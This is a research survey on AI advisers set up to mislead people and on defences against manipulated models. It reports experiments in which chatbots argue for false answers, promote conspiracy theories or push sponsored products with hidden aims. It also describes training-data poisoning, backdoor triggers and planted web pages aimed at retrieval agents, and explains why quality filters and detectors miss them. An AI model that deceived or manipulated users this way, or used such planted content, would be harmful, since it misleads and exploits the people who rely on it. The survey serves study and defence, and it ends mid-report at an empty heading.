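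## What happens when an AI adviser is set up to mislead

A chatbot may correct an ordinary mistake when the user objects, but one instructed to promote a falsehood can keep defending it. It can choose facts that seem to support the false claim, answer objections and praise the user to build rapport. Researchers have measured how much difference such instructions make, mostly by telling ordinary models to argue for a wrong answer or a particular product.

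### What an argument adds to a wrong answer

Even a short explanation makes an AI system's wrong verdict more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 Americans to rate headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The participants then saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a supporting explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

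Explanations of false headlines were less persuasive when they didn't logically support the AI's verdict. People who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were not detectably better protected against misleading explanations. The explanations came from GPT-3, a very old model, and the researchers selected the most coherent ones.

In a conversation, the chatbot can also respond to a person's particular doubts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The first of their four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference between the two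 effects could be due to chance.

The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. False claims therefore seem to account for most of the effect, but a selection of mostly accurate claims could still move people towards theories that were nearly all false. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

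After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims, and belief dropped to 5.8 points below its starting level. People misled by a chatbot outside an experiment are unlikely to be corrected so promptly and thoroughly.

### Learning whom to trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to stop following a misleading adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or an Earth of the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements.

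The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one half the time and an "unhelpful" one never. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer. "Helpful" describes only the first four conversations, so a helpful adviser could be arguing for a wrong answer in the fifth.

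In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, the adviser was right about half the time. Students switched to its answer 95% of the time if it had been helpful on the first four questions, 80% if its record was mixed and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that they got no feedback. They switched 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, so four wrong answers in a row did not make the adviser less persuasive.

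These rates are high partly because the students had little confidence in their own answers. The researchers estimated that about 40% of those in the first experiment would have switched by chance.

The third experiment gave the adviser a harder task. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to either have a conversation with the adviser or see a one-line hint that only named an answer. The table shows how often students gave up their right answer.

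| Form of advice | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students became much less willing to follow an adviser that had been wrong when they received feedback, but showed no sign of learning without it. The consistently wrong adviser did slightly better than the other one, but the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance.

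Across all groups, conversations changed 42% of answers and hints changed 17%. Feedback on the adviser's record had a similar effect on both. Conversation therefore made the advice more persuasive, but there was no clear evidence that it made students better at judging the adviser.

### Human advisers and the advantage of truth

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants told which answer to defend. The researchers recruited adults online, and everyone receiving advice got feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, people came to agree with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 50% of the time.

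The human advisers had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the AI's messages were about four times as long as theirs. The result doesn't show that an AI system would be more persuasive than a professional salesperson or an experienced fraudster.

A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. In the fifth conversation, people switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers sometimes explained right answers so poorly that they got little credit for them.

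Across the four experiments, the AI persuaded people who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong. These figures use only first and fifth conversations, to avoid confusing the effect of a true answer with the effect of the adviser's record. Being right raised the AI's success rate by about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and by 17 points among those who were 90% confident. It therefore helped least when people were unsure, which is often why they ask a chatbot. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

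Some falsehoods were hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day ten. The answer is day nine. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it gave up in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, but by then the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble.

Several features of the experiments probably made people easier to persuade. The first three experiments used students at one American university, nobody earned anything for a right answer, and the questions were so hard that people in an earlier test got only 47% right. But the consent form mentioned deception and the instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong, which may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users. The researchers measured opinions immediately, so it is unclear how long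 the changes lasted.

### The trust miscalibration gap

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam questions each. Every question came with an AI system's answer and a written explanation, but there was no conversation with the system. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong and had explanations written to sound convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

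Fan and colleagues measure the effect with what they call the trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT(q, s) = mean T(u, q, a) − mean T(u, q, b)

T(u, q, a) is the trust that user u reports on question q after reading explanation a, which defends a wrong answer in style s, while explanation b supports the right answer. The gap is the mean of T(u, q, a) over users minus the mean of T(u, q, b). If people judge well, the gap is strongly negative. A gap of zero means they trust wrong answers as much as right ones, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

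The paper emphasises that participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. But these averages cover only the ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation, about 65% of them. When participants relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher, so participants did distinguish somewhat between right and wrong answers.

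The gap depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

A reader can test a mathematical argument by following its steps, but can't check a claim about a drug's effects that way. This may explain part of the pattern, though not why people did so well on history. Difficulty also mattered, as people trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones on easy questions but 0.20 points more on the hardest.

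Younger and less educated people made the least distinction. The gap was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24 and −1.07 for the small group aged 65 or over. It was −0.19 for people without a bachelor's degree and between −0.5 and −0.6 for those with a bachelor's or higher degree.

In Fan and colleagues' data, people who already trusted AI strongly showed the largest drop in trust from right answers to wrong ones of any group defined by initial trust, even though the paper also describes them as especially vulnerable. They rated their trust in right answers at 5.78 and in wrong ones at 4.61, a drop of 1.17. They trusted wrong answers more than other people did because they trusted all the answers more.

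Explanations in a neutral tone with citations or statistics generally earned more trust than flattering or emotional ones. Jones and colleagues, however, found that advisers who opened a conversation with flattery were more likely to succeed. These results don't necessarily conflict. Praise may work better in a conversation than in a paragraph about an exam question, and because Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, it may not have caused the success.

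The ratings measure trust rather than reliance, and nobody had to act on an answer. The gap is between ratings of wrong answers and ratings of right ones, so it doesn't show how much trust the persuasive wording added.

### Hidden aims in buying, investing and health

A company may alter its own chatbot to sell a product without having it state any particular falsehood. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, which they would then receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used a search engine that ranked these books near the top chose one 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. People who used a chatbot that displayed them first but described them neutrally chose one 26.8% of the time. When the researchers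 told the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61.2%.

A warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced it only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced it to 40.7%, but the hidden sales pitch still changed the choice of about one person in seven compared with neutral descriptions. The results were similar for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

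The experiment measured how much chatbots steered participants' choices, and the steering probably did little harm. Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were not detectably more likely to do so. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points.

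In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three that would have harmed them. In the purchases, an assistant with a hidden aim moved people to a harmful option about 61% of the time. The rate for a neutral assistant was 28.3% in the paper's results but 35.8% in its abstract, so the difference is between 25 and 33 points. In the personal conflicts, the rates were 42.3% with the hidden aim and 12.8% with the neutral assistant. Also giving the assistant a set of psychological tactics barely changed the rates from those with the hidden aim alone.

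*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, is the largest of these studies and included medical choices. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to steer them towards one of two investment funds, one of two invented food supplements, or one side of a policy question. A comparison group read equally one-sided cards, so the results show what the conversation added to the effect of biased information.

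The effect was strongest in finance, where the conversation changed more people's preferences and made them more willing to invest a bonus payment. It was weakest in health. The model changed more people's preferred supplement than the cards did when it was told to use manipulative tactics. When given only the hidden aim, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Neither version detectably affected whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

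Patients may still be vulnerable to manipulation despite the weak result in health. The model's safeguards may have made it less persuasive, and the cards in that test may have been unusually convincing because they looked like customer reviews. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people would act on the misplaced trust in medical answers that Fan and colleagues found. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

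The table shows why the effect sizes are difficult to compare.

| Study | What people judged or chose | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | Whether to keep a right answer | One-line hint | 42% gave it up, against 17% |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | A conspiracy theory | Their own earlier belief | Belief rose 13.6 points out of 100 |
| Salvi and colleagues | A book to receive | Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 61% chose a sponsored book, or 41% with hidden intent, against 27% |
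| Sabour and colleagues | Imaginary purchases | Neutral assistant | About 61% moved to a bad option, against 28% or 36% |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Funds, supplements and policies | One-sided cards | Strong effect in finance, weak in health |

The comparison with one-sided cards is the hardest test, because the cards were already persuasive. The book experiment produced a large effect, but most people probably had no strong reason to prefer one unfamiliar book to another. None of the experiments involved a large sum of the participants' own money or a real treatment, so they can't show how often such an adviser would succeed when a mistake would have serious consequences.

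### When people notice

Most people in these experiments did not suspect the adviser. When the bookselling chatbot was openly persuasive, 22% of people reported any bias, and when it hid its intent, 15% did. Those who noticed bias identified the promoted books with 80% accuracy in the first case and 68% in the second.

In the purchasing decisions studied by Sabour and colleagues, 87% of participants called the assistant with a hidden aim helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. That second figure was 29% when the assistant also had psychological tactics. The tactics made the assistant seem more suspicious without clearly making it more effective. In the policy test by Akbulut and colleagues, telling the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its replies that used them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not change more minds. A user who watches for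 pressure or appeals to fear could easily miss a calm adviser with the same aim.

People can also reject a false claim without becoming suspicious of its source. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback accepted 81% of the adviser's true answers and 48% of its false ones when it disagreed with them in the first four conversations. By the fifth conversation, those who had heard only false answers were no less likely to follow the adviser.

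Feedback made people more suspicious of the adviser but did not show them why it was wrong. In the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still switched to its answer. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The difference matters because a person who suspects a mistake may ask the same system again.

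Across the first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of how much they enjoy careful thought were only about 4 percentage points less likely to give in. Those who said they knew more about the subject were no more resistant.

### An adviser that is usually right

Feedback protects people from an adviser that is always wrong, but it can make an adviser that is usually right more dangerous. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback cut the consistently wrong adviser's success rate in misleading students from 48% to 21%. For an adviser that had already been right four times, feedback raised the rate from 38% to 67%. With roughly 50 students in each group, an increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Many students gave up a right answer because feedback had shown them that the adviser was reliable. In the first experiment,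 where students were unsure of their own answers, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded them of a falsehood in 96% of cases.

There is less evidence that trust keeps growing with use. In the fourth experiment, participants sided with the AI that had a perfect record in 83% of first disagreements and 90% of final ones, a rise that could be due to chance. A comparison that better accounted for whether the AI's answers were true suggested a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. They concluded that people mostly start with high trust in AI and lose that trust when they see it fail.

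If that is right, a manipulated system that gives false answers on only one subject may be the hardest to catch, because its users will rarely see it fail. This is an inference, because the experiments used five short conversations and never gave people hundreds of good answers before a false one. Suppose a system gives one false answer in every 1,000, and a user checks one answer in 20 at random. On average, the user will catch one false answer for every 20,000 answers received, after about 1,000 checks, nearly all of which will suggest that the system is reliable. At ten questions a day, receiving 20,000 answers would take more than five years.

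## Technical checks on data, models and answers

Software can check far more answers than a user can, and can do so before anyone reads them. Developers can inspect training data, buyers can inspect a model, and the company running a product can inspect the pages the product retrieves and the answers it gives. Most of these checks look for signs of tampering, such as a changed file or odd writing, because testing whether a statement is true is much harder.

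### Records of where data came from

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from and who has changed it since. It often includes a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's hash. Anyone with the original hash can therefore confirm that their copy is unchanged.

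Hashes are useful because some training sets are only lists of web addresses, and developers download the contents later. Before they do, someone can buy an expired address on the list and replace its contents. According to earlier research cited by Yage Zhang and colleagues in their study of anti-AI tools, an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of a large image collection this way for about $60. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) proposed that the list's maintainer publish a hash of each item, so that developers can discard anything that has changed. This stops later swaps completely, but developers also lose every page whose owner changed it for legitimate reasons.

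Hashing doesn't detect false claims that were already on a page when it was hashed. The same limit applies to a proposal in *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) that developers enter hashes of their training data in a permanent public log before training starts. The log would stop a developer from quietly rewriting the record afterwards, but it wouldn't make the data more accurate. Many source records are also incomplete. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an investigation that found missing or ambiguous source information across widely used datasets, and warns that a model asked to fill the gaps may hallucinate.

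CISA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, covers the whole life of an AI system. It recommends hashes, digital signatures and certification by data suppliers, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*. For pages collected from the web, it suggests judging reliability by how often the same information appears elsewhere. This could expose a comment planted on a single page, but the Pravda network publishes the same claims on about 150 sites, so simply counting pages would make them look more reliable.

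### Why quality filters let falsehoods through

Developers filter training data by how a page is written, which is effective against garbled text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers crafted text to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and a standard quality filter rejected all of it. The researchers had not tried to disguise the text. A fluent sentence naming Marseille as the capital of France would pass such a filter.

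Yage Zhang and colleagues studied a deliberately faulty service and found that filtering its code barely reduced the share that was defective. Of the samples they checked, 66.5% were defective before filtering, compared with 65.2% of those that passed. A classifier trained to recognise educational pages scored the service's text slightly higher than real web pages (1.21 against 1.14).

Stricter text filtering helped only by removing nearly everything. One published filtering process kept 50.8% of the service's text, another kept 13.0%, and a third kept 0.1%. But the third also kept only 1.2% of a sample of real web pages that had already passed another developer's filters. Most of the rejected text failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and that rule removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation.

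A developer could ask a language model to look for factual errors instead. Yage Zhang and colleagues tried this with six models. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human checkers agreed with each other at 0.92. Even a much better model would have to read billions of pages and need a reliable source to check them against.

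Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of a page, so a manipulator gains less by posting the same text repeatedly. Common Crawl had stored 179 pages from one trap for AI companies' crawlers, but only 55 were distinct. Two other tools generate new text for each request or address, and deduplication would have removed only 16 of their 525 stored pages. Deduplication should therefore work better against a propaganda network that copies articles word for word than against one that uses an AI system to rewrite them.

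These filters run before training, when removing a page takes almost no effort. Graf and colleagues note that once a model has learned from a page, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch to remove the page's influence.

### Checking a model before using it

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can calculate a hash of the file and compare it with the one the developer published. This takes minutes and reveals any change to the weights, even one that alters a single fact. The check would have distinguished PoisonGPT, an altered copy of GPT-J, from the original. The hospital has to get the published hash from a source the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace the model on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it.

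A matching hash shows only that the model file is the one its developer released. If the developer trained the model on poisoned data, the hash will still match. A hash also doesn't cover the system prompt or the pages the model retrieves, and a customer who rents a model over the internet has no file to check.

Fine-tuning also causes difficulty because it changes the weights and therefore the hash. A hospital that buys a medical version of an open model can't tell from the hash whether the supplier trained it on good answers or harmful ones. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* proposes that each supplier sign a record of the data and training steps it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* goes further and proposes mathematical proofs of which data went into each update. Either would make it harder to hide an unapproved training set, but somebody still has to judge whether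 the approved data is accurate.

The alternative is to test how the model behaves. A backdoor is easy to confirm if the tester knows the trigger. *Winter Soldier* describes a method that relies on this. Dataset owners plant a harmless secret response, then test for it to find out whether a company trained a model on their data. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it. There are 125 trillion ways to choose three words in order from a vocabulary of 50,000, so testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. Better search methods can narrow this down, but failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that there isn't one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on planted behaviour, says that developers will probably need to monitor models' outputs continually as well as vet their data.

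Belief manipulation needs no trigger, so a tester can find it just by asking about the right subject, but ordinary benchmarks seldom include such questions. If one medical question in 1,000 concerns a certain drug, a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen medical questions has a 37% chance of including none about it. Das and colleagues found their poisoned breast cancer model extremely difficult to distinguish from the clean one using standard measures of answer quality.

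*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises health systems to test specifically for planted misinformation and not to use benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety. A hospital can do this by writing its own questions on the subjects where a false answer would be most harmful or most profitable to someone. Asking each question repeatedly makes a planted claim easier to catch. If the claim appears in 10% of answers, asking the same question 29 times gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Such testing takes experts' time, and it can't cover a subject that nobody thought of.

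### Blocking and screening web pages

A model that has not been tampered with can still repeat a false claim from a page it retrieves. Tingwei Zhang and colleagues tested several ways to defend deep-research agents against planted forum comments. The simplest was to block eight sites where users write the content. This stops an attack that relies on those sites, but not one that uses a smaller forum or a hacked news site.

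Blocking also removes useful pages. The researchers ran 176 questions through one of the systems, Co-STORM, with and without the block. The block reduced the average number of pages retrieved from 12.5 to 10.2 because Co-STORM didn't search for replacements. The researchers write in the paper's abstract that blocking worsens the reports, but they measured only a tiny drop in quality, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that these scores, which came from another AI model, mostly reflect how well the system writes. The scores might greatly understate the loss for someone who needs the blocked forum posts to learn how other customers managed to cancel a contract.

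A less drastic option is to have a model judge each search result before the system uses it. Tingwei Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening only user-written pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and screening every page would add 33–61%. They did not measure how many planted comments the screening would catch. A small, specialised classifier would need less computing power, but nobody has a suitable collection of planted and genuine comments to train it on. It might also reject honest posts that praise a product.

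Statistical checks that need little computation did badly at detecting planted text. The researchers compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones, using perplexity and two related measures of how natural the writing is. The planted snippets looked more natural than the ordinary ones, so a filter for strange text would have kept the advertising and discarded genuine comments. Reversing the rule would not have helped much, because the best of the three measures, given one planted and one ordinary snippet, would have identified the planted one only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

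Checking the finished report worked no better. Reports naming the invented product scored 0.86–0.89 for similarity to clean reports on the same question, where 1 is the closest possible match. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored only 0.72–0.80 against each other. The comparison is uneven, because two reports on the same question are bound to be more alike. But one added sentence barely changes a long report, and in practice the company would have no clean version to compare it with.

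### Limiting the influence of any one page

Some newer systems combine the retrieved pages in a way that stops a small number of them from determining the answer, rather than trying to recognise the bad ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such defence, RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the model answer from each group alone. It then counts the keywords in those answers and writes a final answer from the common ones. A planted passage can affect only its own group's answer, so it can add at most one to the count for any keyword.

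With this design, Xiang and colleagues could prove mathematically that 38% of the answers to one set of questions would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of passages, typically one in ten. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The other 62% of answers might still be right, but there is no proof. In simulations, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

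Reducing each answer to keywords loses information, which matters more in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole pages instead. Suppose a system finds five pages with a phone number for an airline. The model first answers from each page separately, and a second model marks which answers contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict each other. If sets tie, it prefers pages that the search engine ranked higher. If three pages give the airline's number and two give a fraudster's, only the three with the airline's number reach the model that writes the final answer.

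The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages, one containing a hostile instruction. Scores are the percentage of correct answers for news questions and marks out of 100 for biographies.

| Task and defence | No attack | Attack on top-ranked page | Attack on tenth page |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions: none | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| News questions: RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| News questions: ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
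| Biographies: none | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| Biographies: RobustRAG | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies: ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG reduced accuracy by almost nothing when there was no attack, but it slowed answers because the model has to read each page separately first. With a small model, the median time rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for ten pages. A version that samples from 50 pages took 1.32 seconds, compared with 0.25 without the defence.

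Shen and colleagues also prove that the chance of a planted page getting through shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows. The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are corrupt and that the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction. It applies only when there are enough pages, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem for a system that reads ten pages.

A planted page's rank matters a great deal in the version that samples from 50 pages. In a test with a different model, a planted page reached the final set for 61% of questions when ranked first, but under 1% when ranked last. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have had decades of practice at keeping manipulators out of the top results, but fraudsters who plant phone numbers write their pages to rank well and may have little competition on obscure subjects.

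A planted recommendation may also be consistent with every other source. If nine pages praise various Mexican restaurants in Austin and a tenth praises one that doesn't exist, the pages don't contradict each other. Shen and colleagues expect a manipulated answer to differ from the honest ones. That assumption is reasonable for a question with one right answer, but less convincing for the shopping and travel questions on which deep-research agents repeated invented names.

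Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, use geometry instead of contradictions. Their system turns the retrieved passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and forms every possible group of a fixed size. It looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups, then passes on a weighted average of the passages in the group at its centre. With *K* passages, *ε* of them planted, and groups of *n*, the method requires that

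C(*K* − *ε*, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*)

where C(*K*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* passages from *K*. Ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority. If three are planted, only 21 are clean and the guarantee no longer applies.

In one test with 20% of the passages poisoned, Tan and colleagues cut the attack's success rate to 1%, with 71% of answers correct. Their guarantee limits how far planted text can shift the average meaning, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is true. Two help pages that differ only in their phone number have almost the same meaning, so a very small shift could be enough to put a fraudster's number in the answer.

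Other defences work better against many planted pages than against one. The system in *TrustRAG* (2025) looks for clusters of suspiciously similar passages. Several texts written to promote the same falsehood form a tight cluster, but a single planted text is mixed in with the honest ones, and trying to remove it can also remove good passages. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of such defences, also lists methods that train the model itself on misleading documents so that it learns to resist them.

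Every method that relies on a majority fails when most of the relevant pages are false. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't answer correctly from such pages alone. This is normal in a data void, where a fraudster may have written the only page on the subject. A system that finds only one obscure source would do better to tell the user so than to look for a consensus.

### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

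The last chance to check an answer automatically is after the model has written it. Alber and colleagues, who poisoned medical models with vaccine misinformation, screened the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases.

Suppose a model writes that insulin treats low blood sugar. The screening program extracts two medical terms, "insulin" and "low blood sugar", and the relationship between them, "treats". It then looks for that relationship in the graph. The graph links insulin to high blood sugar instead, so the program finds no match and flags the answer as possibly harmful. The check works the same way whether the falsehood came from poisoned training data, an edited weight or a web page, because the graph is separate from all of them.

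The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, a measure called recall. Precision is the share of flagged content that really is harmful. A program that flagged everything would have perfect recall and terrible precision, so researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Alber and colleagues reported an F1 score of 85.7%. With a recall of 91.9%, that implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, which would make the F1 score slightly higher than reported.

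The screen depends on what the graph contains. It may flag a correct statement about a new drug that nobody has added yet, so experts have to keep updating the graph. It can also miss bad advice that contains no false relationship. For example, a hidden instruction to recommend unnecessary MRI scans might produce an answer in which every statement about MRI is true. Most subjects outside medicine have no comparable database, so this method would not help someone looking for a cruise line's phone number.

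### Why most alarms can be false

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, depends on how common harmful answers are. A test set usually contains far more harmful answers than ordinary use does, so a check with 80% precision in a test may have lower precision in a hospital.

Suppose a medical chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and the screen wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The 5% figure is illustrative.

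| | Harmful answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 92 | 4,995 | 5,087 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 94,905 | 94,913 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 92 of the 5,087 alarms (1.8%) are correct. With the same error rates, 80% of alarms would be correct only if about 18% of all answers were harmful. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about one good answer in 1,100 for half of its alarms to be correct.

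The screen is still useful in this example. Among answers it doesn't flag, about one in 12,000 is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. But if a nurse spent two minutes on each flagged answer, reviewing those from a batch of 100,000 answers would take about 170 hours. Blocking every flagged answer automatically would avoid that work, but patients would lose 54 good answers for each harmful one stopped.

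A company can increase the share of correct alarms from the same screen by using it where harmful answers are more likely. If one in 20 answers about a particular drug were harmful, perhaps because someone had targeted that drug, 49% of the alarms would be correct.

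## What users and organisations can do

Automatic checks miss some falsehoods, so users and the organisations that deploy AI have to catch the rest. The usual advice is to check the answer. In experiments, warnings often make people more cautious without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments also used honest warnings about errors researchers had chosen, whereas a manipulator may be able to control the warning as well as the answer.

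### Disclaimers and highlighting

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and photographs of jars of beans to count by eye. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time.

One group saw plain advice. For the other groups, the researchers added a reminder to verify the information, highlighted the words with the lowest model confidence, or removed the final answer and left only the reasoning. The table shows the results for logic questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer.

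| Form of advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer withheld | 37% | 42% |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both clearly reduced over-reliance, but neither clearly improved appropriate reliance, because people also seemed to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved it, on the logic questions but not the jars. That improvement may be luck, because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Final accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups on either task. Across all groups, people got 46% of the logic questions right after seeing the advice, but would have got 62% if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the AI.

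The disclaimer told people to verify the answer, but the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources, so any benefit must have come from thinking harder. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see under every answer.

A disclaimer that a company prints below the chat window would still appear if someone had poisoned the model or planted a web page for it to read, but someone who controls the product could remove it. Even if it stays, it looks the same under true and false answers, so readers can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. Having the model give its reasoning but withhold its answer also gives little protection against manipulation, because a manipulated model still writes the reasoning that leads the reader to the false conclusion.

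Highlighting worked better in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Participants decided which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, with 90 people, an AI search tool halved the time this took. But on a comparison where the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space, 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using an ordinary search engine. Nobody refined their search after getting a wrong answer.

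In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool, which showed some of them measurements in red if the model had given those measurements a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked the more probable measurements in green. The colours may have helped more than in the experiment by Bo and colleagues because they marked only the numbers that decided the choice and people could search again.

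Searching again worked partly because the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every search after the first on that comparison. A tool with a planted figure could repeat it every time. The colours would probably fail too, because they came from the model's own probabilities. Han and colleagues raised the probability of false statements when they edited medical models, so a planted claim could appear in reassuring green. A model that copies a phone number from a fraudster's page may also assign a high probability to each digit. Highlighting is therefore more promising against hallucinations than against manipulation. The encouraging result from Spatharioti and colleagues also comes from GPT-3, a very old model.

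### Sources, explanations and accuracy scores

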